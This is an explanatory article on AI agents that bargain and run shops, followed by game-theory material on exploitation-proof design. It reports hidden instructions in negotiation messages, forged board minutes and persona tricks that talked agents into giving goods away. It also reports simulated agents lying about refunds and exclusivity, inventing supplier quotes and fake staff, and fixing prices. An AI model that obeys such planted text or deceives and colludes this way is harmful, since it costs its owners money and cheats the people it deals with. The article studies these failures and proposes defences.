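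Tone did matter in a much larger competition, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, that MIT researchers reported in the journal PNAS in 2026. Warm agents did better, and ruthless ones often failed to reach a deal. The two results are compatible, because failed negotiations can cancel out the gains from tougher bargaining, as they did for Facebook's toughest bot. Counting only completed deals, as Zhu and colleagues did in their main comparisons with students, can hide this effect.

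Some entrants in the competition won concessions by hiding instructions in their messages. This works when a language model mistakes the other side's text for its owner's instructions and obeys it. Anthropic lists the tactic among the risks of markets run by agents.

A hidden instruction in a message can make an agent lose its owner's money even if the agent believes nothing false about the goods and calculates perfectly. A person reading the same message would probably find the request strange and ignore it. So an agent can protect its owner from bad arithmetic and still expose them to a loss they would have avoided by bargaining for themselves.

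## AI shopkeepers that customers talked into losing money

Customers can talk a language model into a bad deal by openly telling it what to do. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the ChatGPT-based chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. When he asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar, it agreed. He never got the car, because the chatbot could only exchange messages. In 2025, Anthropic gave a language model control of a real shop.

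### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to sell, set prices, ordered stock and answered customers on Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

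Employees got discounts by asking for them. Claudius gave out many discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some goods away. When an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Buying a large batch of metal cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

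One employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Some of the losses were Claudius's own fault, and it would probably have struggled even with honest customers. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when the six-pack cost $15 online. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

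Other shops run by Andon Labs had similar problems. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. The agents ran on six language models. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

In the most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1 during a "happy hour". When a customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the offer was affordable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the happy-hour orders.

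### Better tools and a second agent in charge

The office shop later improved. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), losing weeks became rare as the business moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and opened in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. But Anthropic said the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

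Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which offset some of the savings. A 25% discount on a $4 snack costs the shop $1, but a full refund costs it $4. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, and Anthropic suggests that the business may have made money in spite of Cash.

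Anthropic made several changes at once, so the results don't show how much each one helped. Customers had also started to tire of asking for discounts, so Claudius would have given fewer even if it had been just as easy to persuade.

Some moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive, and the project's staff had to intervene.

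### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic lent the system to journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* says the system started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval.

The reporter Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima republished, says the first version of Claudius was strict while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague, Rob Barry, then accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish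 and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic brought in the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. This version refused special requests until Long produced a forged company document and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, which eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

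Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals because the long conversations had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to the public. Both may have contributed, but the agent's first version also gave goods away in Anthropic's office, often in response to much simpler requests.

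### Why a plea or a forged document works

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which led Claudius to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs similarly described all its agents as "very sycophantic", or too eager to please. It found that reminding an agent about profit helped it resist customers' requests. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but neither company compared the same model before and after training for helpfulness, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did with training for profit.

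Eagerness to please can explain the discounts, but the forged minutes worked because Claudius had no dependable way to check who had written a document or whether they had any authority. A human shop assistant who wanted to please Long could still have phoned a manager, but the "manager" Claudius consulted was another language model reading the same claims. The hidden instructions in the MIT negotiation contest worked for a related reason.

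The number of customers makes both weaknesses more expensive. Suppose each attempt has only a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 140 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁰ ≈ 94%

Real attempts to fool an AI shopkeeper aren't independent, because people learn from what has already worked. In a shared Slack channel, they can see which attempts succeed, and a price cut won by one person can benefit everyone. A customer whose attempt fails loses only a little time. Andon Labs says people usually tried to fool the agent at each of its shops several times a day.

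### Simulated shops that cheated

Agents in the real shops also told customers things that weren't true, but mostly to please them. When Andon Labs asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, who made sure prices were fair, it described a pricing team that didn't exist. When asked for names, it wrote in its private reasoning that it shouldn't "fabricate real names", then invented four people. These lies did little to increase the shop's profits.

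Andon Labs has found more profitable lies in Vending-Bench, its simulation of the same business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version as a simulated year of ordering, pricing and bargaining, sometimes with dishonest suppliers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can email each other. Software simulates the customers, so no real person overpays or goes without a refund.

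The prompt told the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance, according to V2 Radio's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., found that Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. According to Claude World, a fan site, the agent told one supplier that it bought only from them, although it also ordered from their competitors, and got a 40% price cut.

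Andon Labs confirmed the general pattern in its own later posts, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Claude model | When reported | Treatment of suppliers and customers | Treatment of competitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Lied about exclusivity and refunds | Fixed prices |
| Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | By May 2026 | Lied about paying refunds | Fixed prices; used control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices |
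| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | No deception found | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Invented a cheaper quote from another distributor | Fixed prices; planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies |

In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten, so the result is only weak evidence that Fable 5 is more likely to do so. Fable 5's written reasoning is more direct evidence. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run raised the possibility of presenting it as "market stabilization".

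Cheating didn't reliably make models more money. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs, yet it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, neither of which ever accepted such a proposal. Fable 5 also made less money than Opus 4.7 when it ran a business alone.

Opus 4.8 was more honest than earlier models but much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It did better when Andon Labs reduced how much it reasoned, perhaps because it then filled its context window less often, so its honesty may not be what made it gullible. Opus 4.8 also fixed prices even though it fell for scams, so an agent that exploits others isn't necessarily hard to exploit.

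#### Claude Opus 5

The evidence for the latest of these tests comes from news reports. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon broke that commitment by selling below it.

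Both outlets say Opus 5 earned a record average of $11,182 while competing, but TechFeed says that figure is from five runs without competitors. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 came second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. TechFeed is probably right, because Vending-Bench 2 scores are averages of five runs.

TechFeed also reports that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reported an overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as its predecessor's. Both claims could be true, since a model that is honest in most tests may still lie when its instructions reward only profit.

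#### Would these models cheat real customers?

The simulations are weak evidence of how the same agents would treat real people. The models often noticed that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 gave this as a reason to skip a payment. The prompt also encouraged them to treat the exercise as a contest. But an agent could be wrong when it decides that a customer isn't real. Oddly, Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculates that its choices depended on how easily someone could detect each act, not on how much harm it would do.

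The models that gave goods away in real shops were also mostly older than the ones that cheated in simulations. Sonnet 4.5, which accepted the forged board minutes, rejected price-fixing on ethical grounds in Vending-Bench. A fair comparison would test the same model, with the same instructions, with both real and simulated customers.

### Why people take advantage of machines

Anthropic's employees and the *Journal*'s reporters were partly playing, and they knew the company wanted to find weaknesses. Experiments with money at stake give a better idea of how people who haven't been invited to cause trouble treat machines.

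In one experiment, 346 Spanish students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. In repeated play, the students cooperated about 15 percentage points less often with a program than with a person. They expected the program to cooperate, so fear of being cheated doesn't explain the difference.

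The students may have thought the machine wouldn't retaliate. With the example payoffs, a player who defects gains 2 points every round if the partner always cooperates, but gains 2 points only once and then loses 2 in every later round if the partner responds by defecting for the rest of the game. Players who lied more to Cicero may have made a similar calculation. Or the students may have cared less about taking points from a machine. The Osaka bargaining experiment somewhat supports this second explanation, because people accepted more low offers when the AI's earnings could go to a person.

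The program wasn't a language model, and the data date from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested newer systems with a "beauty contest". Each player picks a number, typically from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. With that fraction, someone who expects an average of 50 should pick about 33, but if everyone reasons this way, the best choice falls to 22. Repeating the reasoning leads to zero, the Nash equilibrium.

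People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero cited the models' ability to reason and, more surprisingly, their willingness to cooperate. This is consistent with the Spanish result, because a player who expects cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can profit by defecting, but in a beauty contest zero is the best choice if everyone else is expected to choose it.

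Asking Claudius for a discount was closer to the prisoner's dilemma, except that customers faced no realistic threat of retaliation and there was no cashier who might get into trouble. Most ordinary shop customers would probably never forge board minutes to get free snacks, but it took only one reporter doing so for the whole newsroom to get free goods.

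## Can a system be made that people cannot exploit?

KataGo kept losing to new ring attacks after researchers tried three kinds of defence, and Project Vend's shop kept giving away stock after Anthropic put a second agent in charge. But complete protection is possible in some games. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least the value of the game, on average, against every opponent.

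### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe

Let u(x, y) be a program's average payoff when it plays strategy x and its opponent plays y. The opponent's payoff is then −u(x, y). According to von Neumann's minimax theorem,

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y)

On the left, the program commits to a strategy and the opponent makes the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits and the program replies. Both sides equal the value of the game, v.

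Suppose x* and y* form a Nash equilibrium.

1. The opponent can't gain by leaving y*. In a zero-sum game, this means the program can't lose by it, so u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) for every y. The program can therefore secure u(x*, y*), which makes this number no larger than the left side of the theorem.
2. The program can't gain by leaving x*, so u(x, y*) ≤ u(x*, y*) for every x. The opponent can therefore hold the program to u(x*, y*), which makes this number no smaller than the right side.
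3. Both sides equal v, so u(x*, y*) = v. By step 1, x* earns at least v against any opponent.

The proof assumes nothing about the opponent, so the guarantee holds even against someone who has read the program's code, as long as they can't predict its random numbers. But it covers only the average result, and only up to v. *Best of Both* (2025) notes that in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy wins nothing on average even against an opponent who always plays Rock.

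### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, found a way for a program to exploit some opponents and still secure the value of the game. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). The program risks only what it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes. These mistakes, called gifts, are choices that lower the opponent's expected payoff against an equilibrium strategy.

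Matching pennies contains no gifts, because neither heads nor tails is a mistake against a matcher who shows heads half the time. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows how strict the resulting trade-off is. Suppose the matcher expects the opponent always to show heads, and shows heads itself with probability p. If the prediction is right, the matcher earns 2 − 2p less than a best response would. If the opponent always shows tails instead, the matcher earns 2p less. The two shortfalls add up to 2 whatever p is.

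A small change to the rules makes gifts possible. Suppose the opponent may also pass, and loses half a unit by doing so, whatever the matcher shows. The value of the game is still 0, because a sensible opponent never passes.

In this invented game, the matcher believes that its opponent favours heads. It now keeps an allowance, which starts at zero. In each round, it may play any strategy whose exploitability is no greater than the allowance. After the round, it adds its expected gain to the allowance or subtracts its expected loss, given what the opponent did. Showing heads with probability p, where p is at least one half, has an exploitability of 2p − 1, so with an allowance of 0.5, the matcher can show heads up to 75% of the time.

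| Round | Allowance before | Chance that the matcher shows heads | Opponent's choice | Matcher's expected gain | Allowance after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | Pass | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | Heads | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 100% | Heads | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 100% | Tails | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 100% | Tails | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | Tails | 0 | 0 |

From round 4, the opponent exploits the matcher's belief, but the matcher stops taking risks before its total falls below zero. If the opponent had kept showing heads, the matcher would have gained 5 units over the six rounds. Staying at 50% throughout would have gained 0.5 in either case. So a safe exploiter can end up with less than an equilibrium player, but not less than the value of the game.

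The allowance has to be based on expected gains because actual winnings include luck. For example, a matcher in ordinary matching pennies might play at random in the first round and, if it wins, risk the unit it won by showing heads in the second. An opponent who always shows tails will win half a unit from it on average over the two rounds.

Gifts do occur in poker, such as when a player checks an unbeatable hand in the one-bet game, which costs that player half a pot on average. The program can detect this mistake because both players then show their cards. When a hand ends with hidden cards, the program can safely count only the smallest mistake that fits what it saw.

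Another approach sets the level of risk in advance. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a "restricted Nash response", which assumes that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to the program. In matching pennies against someone expected to show heads 60% of the time, the program shows heads and tails equally often until p passes five in six, then shows heads every time. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* also checks how exploitable each candidate strategy is in the original game.

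### Where the guarantee ends

These results require an exact equilibrium, and nobody can compute one for full-scale poker or Go. An unbeatable strategy for Go exists in principle, but KataGo only approximates it. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual standard of safety is too strict for large games, where even strategies that don't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable.

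Jeary and Turrini therefore measure the allowance from the worst case of the strategy the program already has. Suppose a program with an approximate solution to matching pennies shows heads 55% of the time, which loses 0.1 a round in the worst case. Their method lets the program exploit opponents without increasing this worst-case loss, but an opponent who always shows tails can still win 0.1 a round. The method also requires knowing the program's worst case, which is hard to find in large games, as it was for DeepStack.

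An equilibrium also gives less protection when there are more than two players. Suppose three players each show a coin, and anyone whose coin differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and everyone breaks even on average. But if two of them agree always to show heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses 1 a round on average. The two-player proof fails because opponents can hurt a player without hurting themselves.

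*Safe Equilibrium* proposes a compromise for such games. The player prepares for opponents who usually play a best response but sometimes do whatever would hurt the player most. This gives some protection against hostile opponents without assuming that all opponents are hostile.

In games that reward cooperation, a player who avoids all risk of exploitation can miss out on a much higher score. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Over 100 rounds, a player who always defects is sure of at least 100 points. A player who cooperates until the partner first defects, and defects from then on, is sure of at least 99, and earns 300 with a partner who does the same.

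### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

Designers can also change the rules so that lying brings no advantage. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose an item is worth 80 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 60, a bid of 80 wins the item for 60, a gain of 20. Any other bid above 60 has the same result, and any bid below 60 gives up the gain. If the highest rival bid is 90, a bid of 80 loses and costs nothing. To win, the bidder would have to bid more than 90 and pay 90 for something worth 80.

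The same reasoning applies to any value and any rival bid, so a bidder can never do better than bidding the item's true value. Economists call such a procedure strategy-proof because nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. An agent in this auction doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids, and a more sophisticated rival can't take advantage of its honesty. If winners paid their own bids instead, every bidder would have to guess how far below the true value to bid, and better guessers would profit.

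This protection depends on an honest auctioneer. A seller who can see the sealed bid of 80 could add a fake bid of 79 and collect 79 instead of the real rival's 60. Bidders can also cheat the seller by agreeing to keep their bids low.

### Why no rule can do the same for haggling

An auction relies on competition to set the price, but in much bargaining there is only one buyer and one seller. Each knows their own value for the item and has only a rough idea of the other's. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983, applies when the two values are independent and neither side can be sure that a worthwhile trade exists. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions at equilibrium:

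- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to contribute money.

The theorem covers free-form haggling as well as formal procedures. A mediator could ask both sides for their values and then haggle on their behalf, using the strategies they would have used at equilibrium. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because those strategies were already the best they could do. A procedure that gives people no reason to lie could therefore produce any outcome that haggling can, so if no such procedure meets the conditions, haggling can't either.

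The second-price auction can be adapted so that a buyer and a seller can both safely be honest, but someone else then has to cover a shortfall. The buyer pays the value that the seller reports, and the seller receives the value that the buyer reports, so neither side's report affects their own price. If the item is worth 0.5 to the buyer and 0.3 to the seller, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.5, which leaves a shortfall of 0.2.

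#### A trade that should happen but doesn't

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a single round of bargaining under the same midpoint rule as in the grocery experiments, with both sides naming a price at the same time. Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, they choose

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

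The buyer's formula comes from weighing two effects of raising the bid b slightly. A higher bid adds trades with a few more sellers, each worth v − b to the buyer. It also raises the price of every trade the buyer would have made anyway by half the increase in the bid. Because sellers' asks are spread evenly upwards from 1/4, the two effects balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2. Solving for b gives the formula.

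| Buyer's value | Seller's value | Bid | Ask | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.683 | 0.450 | Trade at 0.567 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.417 | 0.383 | Trade at 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.417 | 0.450 | No trade, although both could gain |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.583 | No trade, and none would help both |

If the buyer and seller in the third row had named their true values, they would have traded at 0.4 and gained 0.1 each. But a buyer who expected sellers to be honest would gain more on average by bidding two thirds of the item's value. This buyer would bid 0.333, which would lower the price to 0.317. Sellers have a similar reason to exaggerate, so neither side would stay honest.

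At this equilibrium, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. That happens in 28% of encounters, although trade would benefit both sides in 50%. The missed trades tend to be less valuable, so the pair still captures 84% of the possible gains on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidized procedure can do better in this example.

These limits apply to any bargaining agent, human or machine, however intelligent or well trained. An agent will lose some good deals if it hides the worst terms it would accept, but revealing them invites the other side to take nearly the whole surplus. An occasional failed negotiation is therefore weak evidence that an agent bargains badly.

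A fixed price removes the reason to lie, with a modest loss of gains from trade. If the price is 0.5 and each side can only accept or refuse, neither can gain by giving a false answer. In this example, they will trade 25% of the time and capture 75% of the possible gains, nine percentage points less than with the best possible haggling. The loss disappears if everyone knows that buyers' values are above 0.5 and sellers' are below it, because both sides will then always accept.

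### Punishing broken agreements

People who deal with each other repeatedly can also protect themselves by punishing cheats. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a DeepMind study by Kramár and colleagues, tested this with Diplomacy programs that made formal contracts about their next moves. One protocol let pairs of players agree to stay out of each other's territory, and the other let them agree on the exact orders for all their units. The programs compared possible contracts by simulating the next turn, and looked for deals that would leave both sides better off than no agreement would.

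When contracts were binding, programs that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as similar programs that couldn't. Kramár and colleagues then let some programs break their contracts. These "deviators" chose the move that would benefit them most if their partners kept the contract, and they won two to three times as often as the programs that always kept theirs.

The researchers tried two defences against deviators, the players that broke contracts. Some programs refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced its advantage but didn't always remove it. Others punished the deviator by choosing moves that maximized their own estimated chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most players did this, deviators won less often than the punishers.

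The researchers then tuned a deviator to keep its agreements until breaking one would bring a large immediate gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. Playing against six punishers, it won 1.7% more often than they did under the peace protocol and 1.0% more often under the protocol with exact orders. It honoured at least 99.7% of its contracts.

When this deviator broke a contract in the peace games, it did so at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of those games, but breaking the contract may not explain much of that win rate, since the deviator waited until it was in a favourable position.

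Punishment removed nearly all the gain from breaking agreements, and almost eliminated broken agreements. But punishers sometimes give up a better move to hurt another player. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is only close to an equilibrium, so programs that kept learning might stop punishing.

It is less clear whether punishment would protect a program from people. These programs played only against each other, and software could check every contract exactly. Promises in ordinary language are much harder to check. A program relying on the software that flagged broken commitments in Cicero's games would often punish people who had kept their word. A customer banned from an online shop can also return under another name.

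### Limits outside the language model

A shop's owner can't compute an equilibrium for conversations with customers, but can still limit the worst case. For example, ordinary software between the agent and the payment system can reject any sale below cost plus 10%, whatever the agent has agreed to. Forged board minutes have no effect on this check, because it only compares the price with the minimum and doesn't use the conversation.

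The limit has to cover every way of giving money away. Discounts, refunds, credits and gifts should share a single budget, so the agent can't cut one and increase another, as the agent in Project Vend did.

The shop's owner could set that budget in the same way as the allowance in the coin game. Suppose a week's sales bring in $200 more than they would have at the floor price. The owner could let the agent spend up to $50 of this on refunds and other favours, and block anything beyond that. The shop would then finish the week at least $150 above the floor, however persuasive its customers were.

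These checks work only if customers can't influence the figures behind them. If the agent enters the cost of a tungsten cube, a customer may persuade it to enter a lower one. Taking the cost directly from the supplier's invoice is safer. For the same reason, changing the price floor should require the owner to log in to a separate system, so that nobody can do it by sending the agent a message. Purchases need their own limits, because a price floor would not stop an agent from buying a PlayStation.

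Such limits cap losses but don't improve the agent's judgement. If enough customers keep pushing, the agent may sell everything at the floor price, so the owner should choose a floor the business could survive on. A strict floor will also block some sensible sales, such as selling a sandwich at a steep discount when it would otherwise be thrown away that evening.

### Matching procedures for language-model agents

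Agents are also harder to manipulate in markets where they don't have to talk to anyone. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with procedures economists designed for assigning people to jobs or schools. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial, five agents, for example job seekers, had to find places at five companies, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. In the formal procedures, each job seeker submitted one ranked list.

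The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance:

1. Each job seeker applies to the company at the top of their list.
2. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
3. Rejected job seekers apply to their next choice, and a company that prefers a new applicant drops the one it was holding.
4. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, the provisional places become final.

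Job seekers can safely list their true favourite first because every place stays open to a better applicant until the end. But under the "Boston" procedure, each acceptance is final immediately. Someone who lists a popular company first and is rejected may find that a less qualified applicant has already taken their second choice, so they can sometimes do better by lying about their favourite.

The study covered three other procedures. In random serial dictatorship, job seekers take turns choosing in a random order. In top trading cycles, they in effect swap their priority at different companies. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gets some job seekers into companies they prefer, but it is not fully strategy-proof.

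| Procedure | Strategy-proof for job seekers | Honest lists from language models | Honest lists from people in earlier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, higher with GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
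| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | Widespread misreporting |

The comparison with people is most reliable for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and two sets of preferences from an experiment with human participants. The models were more honest than people under both versions. Unlike people, they were also more honest under the strategy-proof version than under the other.

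Top trading cycles is the main exception. Honesty is the best strategy there too, but Gemini was less honest there than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, where lying can help. The agents may have misunderstood the more complicated rules or looked for an advantage that didn't exist. GPT-5.2 also submitted fewer honest lists when the prompt described a job market than when it described the same problem as choosing schools or nurseries.

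Agents that lied under the Boston procedure tended to get places they preferred, but lying often backfired under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. A procedure that is only roughly strategy-proof can therefore hurt both honest agents and those that try to manipulate it.

Some agents named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. They may have been recalling published advice, so agents might report less honestly at first under a new strategy-proof procedure. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of such procedures so that future models can learn from them.

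The formal procedures also generally produced better matches than negotiation. A result is stable if no job seeker and company would both rather be matched with each other. Deferred acceptance produced stable results in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, no setting had stable results in more than 60% of trials. Negotiation worked better when job seekers could choose whom to talk to, and in a few of those settings nearly every result was stable.

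The study fixed the companies' rankings, so it tested honesty only among agents acting for the side that applies, such as job seekers. But the economist Alvin Roth proved that no procedure can always produce stable matches and also be strategy-proof for both sides. Under deferred acceptance, an agent acting for a company can sometimes get a better applicant by lying about its preferences.

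## Can a system be made that does not exploit people?

A price floor only protects a shop from its customers. To protect customers from the shop's agent, a designer could aim for one that never states falsehoods, keeps its promises, discloses that it is a machine and doesn't use people's weaknesses against them. An agent can meet most of these aims and still exploit people's weaknesses.

Suppose a man is selling a bicycle online for $500. A buying agent introduces itself as an AI. It has learned from his earlier sales that he cuts his price by 10% whenever a buyer goes quiet for a day. It goes quiet for a day three times, accepts his price of about $365 and pays on time. Its owner would have paid $500. The agent has said nothing false, broken no promise and been open about being an AI, but it has saved its owner about $135 by using a habit the seller may not know he has.

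A ban on using people's weaknesses is hard to define exactly, because any buyer has to respond to how a seller behaves. One workable rule is to hide each person's history from the agent, so that it uses the same strategy with everyone. Pluribus and Ataraxos played this way. Such an agent would still profit from common mistakes, but it couldn't seek out the people who make the most mistakes.

### Training against deception

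Training a bargaining model only for profit probably makes it less honest, as the grocery experiments suggested, so a designer might also penalize it for deceiving the other side. That requires a definition of deception that a computer can check. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use one that Ward developed with other colleagues. An agent deceives another about a claim if:

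1. it intentionally causes the other agent's decision;
2. the other agent believes the claim, and the claim is false;
3. the deceiver doesn't believe the claim.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. It intends an effect if it would have been willing to follow a different strategy had the effect been certain to happen anyway.

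Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. A signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and its opponent can't see which. The signaller defends or retreats, then the opponent decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

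At equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent would attack only if the signaller retreated. A weak signaller earns 2 points by defending and would earn 1 by retreating. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and earn 3. It defends only to keep the opponent from attacking, so it intends that effect. The opponent behaves as if the signaller were strong, which meets the last condition in the definition of deception. A successful poker bluff would count as deception for the same reasons, so a program trained to avoid everything the definition covers could not bluff.

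The researchers tested two training methods. "Path-specific objectives" trains the signaller as if its actions had no influence on the opponent, so a weak signaller has no reason to look strong. "Shielding" starts from a strategy known to be honest and accepts an improved strategy only after checking that it would not deceive anyone in any possible situation.

Both methods produced honest play in this game. In another game, the signaller could earn points only by influencing which of three numbers the opponent bet on. Occasionally it could earn more by misleading the opponent. Shielding produced the best honest strategy, but the signaller that was trained as if it had no influence learned nothing. A bargaining agent would have the same problem, because it earns nothing unless the other side agrees.

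Shielding would be hard to use in real bargaining. The test games had only a handful of situations to check, while a conversation about a bicycle could lead to countless situations. Checking would also require knowing what the seller believes after each message. Sahbane and colleagues suggest that larger problems may require checking a random sample of situations, but a sample could miss rare lies.

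### Why manipulation is harder to penalize

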